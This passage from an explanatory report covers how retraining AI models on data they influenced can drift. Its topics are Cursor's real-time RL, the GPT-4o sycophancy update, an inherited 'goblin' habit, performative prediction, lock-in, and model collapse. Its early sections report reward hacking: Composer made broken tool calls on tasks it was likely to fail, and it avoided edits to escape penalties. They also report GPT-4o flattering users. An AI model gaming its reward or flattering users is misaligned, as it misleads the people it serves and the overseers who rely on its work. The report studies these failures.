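Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions would hardly change (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so users mainly saw fewer unwanted suggestions.

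Cursor also retrains Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they can release a new version as often as every five hours, after automatic tests for serious regressions. A comparison between groups of users showed modest gains, with the new version's edits staying in the code 2.3% more often and users sending 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies.

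Fast training also exposed flaws in the pipeline. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. These examples carried no penalty, so Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise code it had not written. The team noticed this because the share of replies that contained edits was falling, and changed the reward.

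They argue that real users make this kind of cheating harder to get away with, because they complain when the work isn't done. This argument is more plausible for code than for personal advice, which users can like even when it is bad.

GitHub trains on similar signals, though it does not describe a training cycle that takes only hours. It reports that people accepted more suggestions in several programming languages after it trained on data from Microsoft employees. Under its 2026 policy, GitHub also collects outputs that individual customers accept or modify.

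### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains its chat models on a weighted combination of rewards for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

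Adding a ratings signal can make training favour a flattering answer over a frank one, even when the main signal ranks the two correctly. Suppose the main signal gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the ratings signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. With the main signal alone, training favours the frank answer. If the ratings signal receives 30% of the weight, the frank answer scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68 and the flattering one scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69, so training favours the flattering answer.

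OpenAI's pre-release tests did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small share of users also had positive results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it.

The trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because it measured thumbs ratings, users' preferences between answers and how much people used the model. If training makes a model better at winning approval, a test that measures approval will show an improvement. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

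The case is strong evidence that ratings can contribute to a harmful change, but it does not isolate their effect. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to use thumbs-up data at all, because people do not understand all the ways it can go wrong. But leaving ratings out would discard useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

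### The goblins that no user asked for

In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in tone, OpenAI examined the model's verbal habits. The word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since its launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to a personality setting called "Nerdy".

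Answers with the Nerdy setting made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers. The setting's instructions asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. The rest came from an automated reward signal, not users' ratings. OpenAI had used this signal in training to encourage the Nerdy style, and in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the signal gave higher scores to answers with goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem.

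The habit then spread to answers written without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion as in answers written with them. OpenAI describes a loop in which playful answers earned higher rewards, some of those answers mentioned goblins, and the company reused model-written answers as examples for later training. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

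OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy setting, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them in Codex, its coding tool.

The increase in GPT-5.5 is consistent with the habit having passed through reused answers, though OpenAI did not report training the same model without those answers for comparison. The answers went from one model's training into the next, so this loop, unlike the one in the GPT-4o case, did not require users, although their complaints helped expose it.

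## What repeated retraining on self-influenced data converges to

A company that trains a model on logged conversations usually does so again for the next model, and each new log partly reflects the previous model's answers. Over many rounds of retraining, the model may stop changing, swing back and forth, or drift further from where it began. Even if it stops changing, it may be worse than another model the company could have deployed.

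### Data that depend on the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) sets out the mathematics that most later work uses. In the paper, a prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Here they come from the distribution map D(θ), which gives the data that arise once a model with parameters θ is in use. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss, or error, on a data point z. The performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

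PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} [ ℓ(z; θ) ].

The parameters appear twice in this formula because they determine both which data arise and how well the model fits them.

Perdomo and colleagues describe retraining as repeated risk minimization. The company deploys the model θ_t, collects the resulting data, and picks the model that fits those data best:

θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_t)} [ ℓ(z; θ) ].

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it has influenced returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

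### When retraining settles down

Suppose a model makes a single numerical prediction, θ, and people react to it so that outcomes have a mean of 10 + 0.5θ. With squared loss, the best fit to any set of outcomes is their mean. If the first model predicts 0, the outcomes average 10, so retraining gives a prediction of 10. That prediction raises the average to 15, the next raises it to 17.5, and the sequence converges to 20. Retraining would not change a prediction of 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

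If the mean is 10 + 1.2θ instead, retraining gives 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and ever larger numbers. A stable prediction exists at −50, but retraining from any other starting point moves away from it. In practice, something would eventually stop the growth, such as running out of people to influence.

In both cases a higher prediction leads to a higher outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* contrasts these self-fulfilling predictions with self-negating ones, such as a warning that a patient will return to hospital, which prompts care that keeps the patient at home. If the mean outcome is 10 − 0.5θ, where θ is the prediction, repeated retraining gives predictions of 10, 5, 7.5 and 6.25, which alternate above and below 6.67 and eventually settle near it. If the mean is 10 − 1.2θ, the swings grow with each retraining.

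Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

ε < γ/β.

- ε is the sensitivity, the furthest the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure this with the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, which sets how sharply it must curve upwards around its lowest point. When γ is large, the data pin down the best model firmly.
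- β is the smoothness of the loss, the most its slope can change when a data point or the parameters change by one unit. When β is large, a small change in the data can pull the best model a long way.

If two models differ by some amount, their data differ by at most ε times that amount, and the models trained on those data differ by at most εβ/γ times the original amount. When εβ/γ is below 1, differences shrink with every round. In the examples above, β equals γ, so εβ/γ is 0.5 or 1.2.

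Without a limit on sensitivity, there may be no stable model. One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples can be applied to a navigation app that predicts congestion on a scale from 0 to 1. If it predicts ½ or more, drivers avoid the road and congestion falls to 0. If it predicts less, everyone takes the road and congestion rises to 1. Retraining makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and it is completely wrong each time. Always predicting ½ would give a quarter of the squared error.

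### A stable model need not be a good one

In the first example, the stable prediction of 20 also has the lowest performative risk, as long as predictions don't affect the spread of the outcomes.

Suppose outcomes always average 1 but become more varied as the prediction rises, with variance 1 + 0.5θ². The loss is ½(z − θ)². Retraining again picks the mean, so it reaches θ = 1 after one round and stays there. The performative risk is

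PR(θ) = ½(1 + 0.5θ²) + ½(1 − θ)².

This equals 0.75 at θ = 1 and reaches its minimum, 0.667, at θ = 2/3. The lower prediction misses the average by a third, but it also makes the outcomes less varied, which reduces the value by more than the miss increases it.

Retraining cannot find this better model because it compares models only on the data the current one produced. Even if the company deployed θ = 2/3, the outcomes would still average 1. A prediction of 1 would fit them better, so the next round would return to the worse model.

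When people react only weakly, a stable model is usually nearly as good as the best one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two models' parameters differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this bound can be too loose to be useful. In a simple version of the paper's example, the loss is −θz + ½θ² and the data are z = 0.75θ. Retraining sets θ equal to z, so θ shrinks by a quarter each round and tends to 0. The performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. Retraining therefore converges to the worst model available, even though the condition ε < γ/β holds.

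Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas repeated and cannot tell whether those ideas make sense outside it. A chatbot could end up like this if it taught its users to expect flattery and was then trained on their ratings. Retraining would leave it unchanged, even if users would have been happier with a franker model once they were used to it.

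An optimal model can also be bad for the people it affects. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stability and optimality with a biased coin, and the same formula can describe the bank. Suppose that in the riskier of two equal groups of borrowers, the default rate is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the bank's prediction exceeds 50%. A prediction of 75% is stable, because exactly 75% then default. The optimal prediction is 83.3%, which leads 76.7% to default. The bank's average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833 because the outcomes have become easier to predict, although its prediction is now too high and more of these borrowers default. (In the safer group, the predictions and defaults shift downwards by the same amounts.)

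### When a group counts its own beliefs as evidence

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study a similar loop in which people and an AI learn from each other's beliefs. In their model, an AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, every participant takes a new, imperfect measurement and combines their own evidence with the beliefs others report.

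A trust matrix records how much weight each participant gives to each of the others. The AI gives every person a weight of λ₁, which measures how strongly it learns from its users. Every person gives the AI a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means accepting the other side's stated certainty at face value, and 0 means ignoring it. People do not consult one another.

The problem is double counting. A person reports a belief, the AI learns it, and the person then takes the AI's answer as independent confirmation. The person becomes more confident, and the AI learns from that confidence too.

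Let certainty be one divided by the variance of a belief, and let p_t be the certainty that a participant's own measurements justify by round t. The AI's certainty a and each person's certainty h then follow

a_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + (N − 1) · λ₁ · h_t

h_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + λ₂ · a_t.

Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the borrowed certainty by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this number is below 1, the echoes fade and everyone's belief converges to the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while genuine evidence grows only steadily. New measurements soon count for almost nothing, and the group stays near the value that its early measurements suggested. Qiu and colleagues prove that the probability of ever converging to the true value is then zero. (Their theorem is printed with the symbol for a participant's private estimate, but the proof concerns these combined beliefs.)

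With 101 participants, N − 1 is 100, so the multiplier exceeds the threshold of 1 once each side gives the other's certainty a weight of more than 0.1 (100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1). At weights of 0.09, the multiplier is 0.81, and only about 12% of the borrowed certainty remains after ten round trips. At weights of 0.11, the multiplier is 1.21, and the borrowed certainty grows to nearly seven times its original size after ten round trips.

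Like εβ/γ, this multiplier measures how much an influence grows or shrinks each time it goes round the loop. But in the earlier example the predictions diverged above the threshold, whereas here the belief stops changing while the certainty keeps growing.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in ordinary language. The small model GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions on topics from a Reddit debate forum, and an authority that summarised their views and reported them back. On all four topics, opinions moved towards one end of the scale. This shows that such a loop can narrow opinions, but the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. Because one model played every part, its own biases may also have affected the outcome.

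### Whether real users are past the threshold

A chatbot with many users could easily cross the threshold if the AI gives each person the same weight however many people there are. With a million people, weights just above 0.001 on each side would be enough. If the AI averages its users instead, each of 100 people gets a weight of 1/100, and the multiplier becomes 100 × 0.01 × λ₂ = λ₂. The group then crosses the threshold only if people treat the AI's stated certainty as worth more than face value. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that trust in each member tends to fall as a group grows. Nobody has measured λ₁ or λ₂ for a real chatbot, so the result for 101 participants does not show that actual users are past the threshold.

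Crossing it may also do little harm in the model itself. The theorem rules out convergence to exactly the right value, but the group can still come very close. With 101 participants and weights of 0.11, the final belief would typically miss the truth by only about 3% of the error in a single measurement, because it averages many people's early measurements. Lock-in matters more when early errors are shared, for example because everyone read the same mistaken article, or when the truth later changes. The group would then correct itself slowly or never.

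Real chatbots also learn from sources other than their users' opinions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that fact-checking and abilities that do not come from people could prevent lock-in, but they leave open how strong these effects are.

### The test on WildChat

Qiu and colleagues looked for a loss of diversity, an early sign of lock-in, in about 838,000 WildChat conversations from a single year. They removed nearly 98,000 that probably came from scripts. A language model then listed the concepts in the rest, and software arranged 5.4 million concepts in a tree, from broad groups at the top to specific ideas at the bottom. The main tests use only what users wrote, and only the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

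Their main measure, lineage diversity, is

D = 1 − log( E[ |T| / |T_uv| ] ) / log |T|.

Here |T| is the number of concepts in the tree, and |T_uv| is the number in the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts, u and v. Unrelated concepts meet only near the top of the tree, so their shared branch is large and D is close to 1. If every concept is the same, D is 0. In a tree of a million concepts where each pair shares a branch of 1,000, |T|/|T_uv| is 1,000 and D = 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

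The overall trends gave mixed support. The diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. Some users may have moved certain tasks from one model to the other, though Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference.

They then examined the dates on which WildChat switched to a new version of the same model. A regression kink design fits separate curves to the data before and after a date and tests whether the slope changes abruptly there. Most other influences change gradually, so an abrupt change suggests that the switch caused it. On the main measure, diversity took a statistically significant downward turn at all three switches for which they had data. The result for the last GPT-3.5 switch was less clear, with a significant fall on only two of six measures and a rise on another that narrowly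 missed significance.

A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users, between about 180 and 270 people depending on the measure. It controlled for user identity, time, language and several other factors. The estimated change in diversity after version changes was negative on all six measures, but statistically significant on only two (p = 0.030 and 0.035). The result on the main measure was not significant (p = 0.07). Neither of the two significant results would remain significant under a strict correction for running six tests, although that correction is harsh when the measures overlap.

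Even a clear fall at each switch would not establish the full loop, in which the new version learns from users the old version influenced and then narrows their ideas further. A new version could produce the same fall by writing in a different style or refusing more political questions. Topics are also an imperfect guide to beliefs, since someone can ask about fewer political subjects without changing any opinion. And WildChat's users ask about different things than ordinary chatbot users do.

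Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why diversity fell. They recommend randomised experiments, which AI companies could run on their own chatbots. Outside researchers could run similar ones with a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for some users.

### How well the assumptions fit language models

Strong convexity requires the loss to be shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. A language model's loss does not have this shape as a function of its weights, and the guarantee can fail without it. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a linear loss in which retraining switches the model's parameter between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the data react to the model.

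In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) avoid part of this problem by working with a model's predictions instead of its weights. Squared error is bowl-shaped as a function of the prediction, whatever network produced it. They also assume that people react to predictions, which is more realistic because users see a chatbot's answers, not its weights. Under these assumptions, they prove that retraining a neural network can converge to a small region around a stable model.

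In return, they need a stricter limit on how the data change in response to the model. They measure this change with the chi-squared divergence, which becomes infinite if a new model leads to data that were impossible under the old one. This is hard to reconcile with chatbots, whose answers can create new subjects. For example, users could ask Grok about its "MechaHitler" posts only after it had written them.

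Mofakhami and colleagues also experimented on a model very different from a language model. They trained a two-layer network with six hidden units on loan data, and simulated applicants who changed some of their details after a rejection. In that setting, the convergence guarantee for neural networks applies only if every applicant has at least about a 67% chance of rejection. Retraining did converge when the guarantee applied.

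Another difficulty is that no one knows what the distribution map looks like for a real product. In their 2026 survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues say they know of no work that has recorded one by deploying a series of models and collecting the data each produced. Such a record would cover only the models tried, could become useless when the model's design changed, and could be expensive or unethical to collect. Most experiments instead take an existing dataset and add simulated reactions.

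The standard theory also assumes that a given model always leads to the same data, whichever models people used before. But chatbot users remember earlier models, and pages that quote those models stay online. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe extensions in which the new data depend on both the previous data and the current model. Retraining can still converge if the new data's combined reaction to the two is weak enough.

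The basic setup also assumes that people have finished adapting to a model before the company retrains it. Cursor collects data for the next version of Tab within two hours, when programmers have probably only begun to adjust to the current one. Many people also use several chatbots, so each company's data depend on other companies' models as well as its own. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite an analysis in which such a system converges under some conditions and becomes chaotic under others.

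Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a weaker guarantee, proved by Li and Wai, that does not need a bowl-shaped loss. Retraining in small steps can reach a point where further small adjustments barely improve the model's fit to the current data. This is a more realistic goal for a large neural network, but a very different model might still fit those data better.

A company could estimate how sensitive its data are to the model by making small, deliberate changes to the deployed model and watching how users respond. Until someone does this for a chatbot, nobody can say which side of the convergence threshold that chatbot is on.

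## What happens when models train on model-written data

Retraining can damage a model even when nobody reacts to the model, a problem that the theory of performative stability does not cover. If each new model is trained on text that the previous one wrote, rare facts and unusual phrasings tend to disappear while mistakes build up, which researchers call model collapse. Chatbot answers end up on web pages and in conversation logs, and companies train new models on both.

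### Why copies of copies lose information

Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and a model writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. Even if the model mentions the fact at the same rate, the chance that none of its documents contains it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, the successor never sees the fact and cannot pass it on. If every model learns only from its predecessor's 1,000 documents, the chance that the fact has disappeared rises to about 84% after ten generations. A larger dataset would protect this fact, but it would also contain other facts that appear only once, each with the same 37% chance of being lost in the next generation.

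A bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, loses information in a similar way. Draw n numbers from the curve and fit a new one by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. Then draw the next n numbers from the new curve. The fitted variance measures spread around the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean does. The fitted variance v is therefore slightly too small on average:

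E[v_{t+1}] = (1 − 1/n) · E[v_t].

With n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% per generation, and about 37% is left after 100 generations (0.99¹⁰⁰). With n = 10,000, about 99% is left after 100 generations.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, a standard correction, keeps the average variance at its original level, but the curve still collapses. A few runs become very wide and hold the average up, while the median run's variance falls to about 36% of its original level after 100 generations. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that, with this correction, the variance tends to zero and the expected distance from the original data grows without limit. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the distance grows because the mean drifts away, not because rare values disappear.

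Limited samples are the main cause of collapse, but each model also adds its own errors. A single bell curve cannot represent two separate clusters of data, however many points it is fitted to, and will place many of its predictions in the gap between them. Training may also fail to find the best available model. The next model learns these errors as if they were real patterns in the world.

### The experiment that made the problem famous

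Shumailov and colleagues tested the process on OPT-125m, a small Meta language model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. They then prompted the model with every block of 64 tokens in the collection to generate the next 64, producing a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset, repeated these steps for later models, and did five separate runs.

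By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Performance fell only slightly when each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data.

Without the original data, the damage was limited: according to Schaeffer and colleagues, who examined an earlier version of the paper, perplexity rose, fell back and levelled off at 12.5–50% above the first model's.

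The set-up probably made the text narrower than ordinary chatbot use would. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so unusual wording was already scarce before any retraining. Adding a penalty on repeated phrases pushed the models towards worse continuations and doubled perplexity compared with the original experiment.

### Adding data instead of replacing it

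Text on the internet usually remains available after a model trains on it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared two ways of building each new dataset. In one, the latest model's text replaced all earlier data. In the other, it was added to the original data and everything that earlier models had written.

Researchers trained language models with 9 to 125 million weights from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. When they replaced the training data with model-written stories each generation, the models got worse each time, and faster if the stories were generated with less random word choices. When they added the new stories to the earlier data instead, error on held-out stories stayed level or fell. Dataset size did not explain the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the replacement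 set was as large as the accumulated one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the initial "real" data were synthetic.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also prove a result for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. Each round adds T data points, with labels from the latest model plus random noise of variance σ². If data accumulate, the expected error after n rounds, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

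σ²d / (T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. This is because the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the accumulated data, so its noise has 1/i of the influence and adds 1/i² to the squared error. If each round's data replace the previous round's instead, the sum becomes n and the error keeps growing.

Suppose σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111, so that the first model's error is 0.1.

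| Training data in round 100 | Error |
|---|---|
| The latest model's batch only | 10 |
| 100 batches, all from the latest model | About 0.52 |
| The original data and 99 synthetic batches | About 0.16 |

In the middle row, the error still grows without limit, but only logarithmically. Keeping the original data keeps the error lower, even though that data makes up only 1% of the total by round 100. Accumulating data indefinitely adds at most 64% to the first model's error, while a single round of replacement doubles it.

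The theorem assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the inputs are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and that T is at least d + 2. It also assumes that each round reuses the same inputs, adds the same number of points with fresh noise of the same size, and keeps every output. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result beyond this setting. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that maximum-likelihood models can avoid collapse under standard assumptions even as the share of real data vanishes, as long as each round has enough samples. It also constructs artificial cases where those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

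Accumulation did not fully protect image models. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of them on photographs of faces, error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses and accessories.

### A dispute partly about words

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches the much more pessimistic conclusion that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks towards zero. *Context Collapse* (2026), which surveys this work, reports that a synthetic share of 0.1% can be enough to stop a model from improving.

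A simple example shows how such a small share can matter. Suppose real numbers average 0, synthetic numbers average 0.5, both have a variance of 1, and 0.1% of the training data are synthetic. The synthetic data shift the estimated average by 0.0005, however much data the model gets. Beyond about 4 million data points, this fixed error is larger than the random error, and adding more of the same mixture barely helps. But an error of 0.0005 is tiny, so the theorem is compatible with a model that is already very good when it stops improving.

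*Strong Model Collapse* also applies a stricter test than Gerstgrasser and colleagues do. It compares a mixed dataset with an equally large one that is entirely real, so synthetic data replace real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error grows without limit as synthetic data are added to the real data. A model's error can stay bounded and still be higher than if the model had trained on the same amount of real data.

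Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some are based on average error, others on the loss of rare cases or the appearance of invented ones, and one on how much a model gains from extra data. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round of training and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who define collapse as unlimited growth in error, cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids it.

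The bell curve results are similarly ambiguous when the share of real data is fixed. If 10 of the 100 numbers in each generation are fresh real data, the expected variance settles near 95% of its original value. With one real number in 100, it settles near 66%. Neither case is collapse if collapse means a variance of zero, but permanently losing a third of the variance would be serious for anyone who cares about rare cases.

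How much real data larger models need is still disputed. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports evidence that small, fixed proportions are insufficient, but leaves the exact requirement open. *The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, 2026) describes a study in which tiny amounts may be enough. Part of the disagreement may be due to how much loss each study tolerates.

Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that future models will lose some rare cases but that their average error will not grow catastrophically. Two of them also worked on the accumulation experiments, so they are not neutral, but their case against pure replacement is strong. Their argument about time is weaker. They calculate that, with as much text as the web holds, a simple model of resampling could run for trillions of generations before total collapse, when only one outcome remains. But a fact that appears once in the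 data can vanish in the first generation, however large the dataset is.

### How selection changes the result

Most of these experiments keep whatever the model writes. In practice, software or people discard much of it. Let s(x) be the probability that someone keeps an output x. If a new model learns the retained outputs perfectly, its probabilities are

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · s(x) / Σ p_t(x′) · s(x′),

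where the sum covers all possible outputs x′. The formula applies to automatic checks as well as to human taste.

If 80% of a model's answers are correct, and a verifier (a program that checks answers) keeps 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, about 95% of the retained answers are correct. Training on them can therefore improve a model. Jin and colleagues' work on chat logs supports this, since most of their gains depended on a filter that discarded low-quality rewrites. But a verifier that reliably accepts one kind of mistake will make that mistake more common. Checking for correctness also doesn't preserve variety among correct answers.

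People select model-written text by preference as well as by correctness, publishing the story they enjoyed and deleting the dull one. *Technohybridism* (2026) describes a social loop in which people or institutions select which machine-written text persists, and that text becomes future training data.

Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering and half are frank, and people keep 60% of the flattering ones and 40% of the frank ones. If each new model learns only from the answers people kept, 60% of the next model's answers are flattering. The share reaches 88% after five rounds and 98% after ten. This drift towards what people keep doesn't come from sampling error, so even unlimited data would not prevent it.

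Accumulation slows this drift without stopping it. If an equally large batch of selected answers joins the pool each round, about 69% of the pool is flattering after ten rounds, and the share keeps rising towards 100%. So the theorem about accumulated data does not cover a loop in which people consistently favour one kind of answer. Fresh human writing does limit the flattering share. If human writers are evenly split between the two styles and supply half of every new training set, the share settles at 59%. If they supply a tenth, it settles at 87%.

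Selection also protects against the crudest kind of collapse, since hardly anyone would publish the list of jackrabbits. Differences in taste can also prevent drift. If as many people prefer frank answers as flattering ones, the average s(x) is the same for both. Nobody knows how far these effects cancel out, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues left human filtering for future work.

### How much of the web models now write

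Future models will learn from a web that already contains a lot of machine-written text, but estimates of the share vary widely depending on what researchers count. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) samples English pages of any age, while *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers only newly published English websites. Ahrefs' *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content* (2025) counts any new page in which the company's own detector finds some AI text.

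| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with no English, August 2026 | 17.0% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, with a date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
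| Ahrefs | New pages with any AI text, April 2025 | 74.2% |

The 32.8% and 10% figures are hard to reconcile, because both come from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for training data, and both teams used a version of the same detector. Visokay and colleagues corrected for the errors of their detector, which caught about 72.5% of fully AI-generated text on English benchmarks. If Bestvater and colleagues' detector missed as much and wrongly flagged 1% of human pages, correcting for this would raise their 10% only to about 13%. Differences in cut-offs and in the choice of pages probably explain much of the remaining gap. For instance, Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

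Detectors are also less accurate on some kinds of page. Visokay and colleagues' main detector flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022 as AI-written, though language models wrote almost nothing on the web then. It caught only 36% of AI-written text in a test of other languages. The 35% figure covers only pages that carry a publication date. Only 10–15% of pages do, and according to Pew Research Center's methodology for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, they are not a random sample.

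Still, the share of AI text on the web is clearly rising. Visokay and colleagues estimate that across all languages it grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share in a training set may be quite different, because developers filter web pages and give some sources more weight. AI text is much rarer on .edu and .gov sites, at about 6%, than on .com sites, at 29.5%. Developers who want to remove AI text have to rely on imperfect detectors. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the experiments on collapse give no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection of text is contaminated.

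AI-written pages also differ from human-written ones in ways that a later model could learn. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning, and that their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. They found no significant sign that the web became less accurate as AI text spread. The positive tone could come from the models, from people's choices about what to publish, or from the kinds of site that use AI most.

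### From laboratory loops to deployed assistants

None of this work shows that web text from earlier models has made a recent frontier model worse. Dolezal and colleagues call collapse an "empirical concern", but they measured web pages and did not train any models. Newer models have kept improving, but more computing power and better training methods could be hiding any harm. A proper test would be to train the same large model twice, with and without recent AI-written pages, and compare the results on rare subjects as well as on average.

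The closest evidence from a frontier company is OpenAI's account of the goblins, in which a verbal habit seems to have passed from one model to the next through reused answers. Because the change was an added quirk rather than a loss of accuracy, it fits definitions of collapse that count invented or exaggerated features, but not those that require error to grow.

Companies can avoid the worst conditions tested in laboratory experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading developers already have web text from before AI writing became common and can keep training on it. But that text does not cover recent events, for which developers depend on pages that may be partly machine-written. The machine-written text also comes from many companies' models. Dolezal and colleagues say it is unknown whether collapse happens only when a model learns from its own predecessors or also when many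 different models learn from one another.

The experiments also had no users. OPT-125m continued the same Wikipedia passages in every generation, whereas people ask an assistant new questions, correct its mistakes and tell it about events after its training. What they write can add information the model lacked, which is why Shumailov and colleagues expect records of genuine human interactions to become more valuable. But users can also speed up the loss of rare cases, because people whom an assistant serves badly may leave, and their questions then disappear from the next training log.

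## What recommender systems show about feedback loops

Most experiments on model collapse leave out users. Recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or posts that a person sees, have had users in the loop for decades. The loop usually runs like this:

1. The recommender picks a few items from a catalogue and displays them.
2. The user clicks on some of them.
3. The platform logs the clicks.
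4. It retrains the recommender on the log.
5. The retrained recommender picks the items for the next visit.

### What a click records

A click shows that a user preferred an item to the others on the screen, but it gives no information about the items the recommender left out.

Suppose two songs are equally appealing, and 20% of the people who see either one click on it. The platform shows the first song to 900 people and the second to 100, so the log contains 180 clicks for the first and 20 for the second. A recommender that ranks songs by clicks will then show the first one even more. Dividing clicks by displays would correct for the difference in exposure, but a song that nobody has seen has no click rate.

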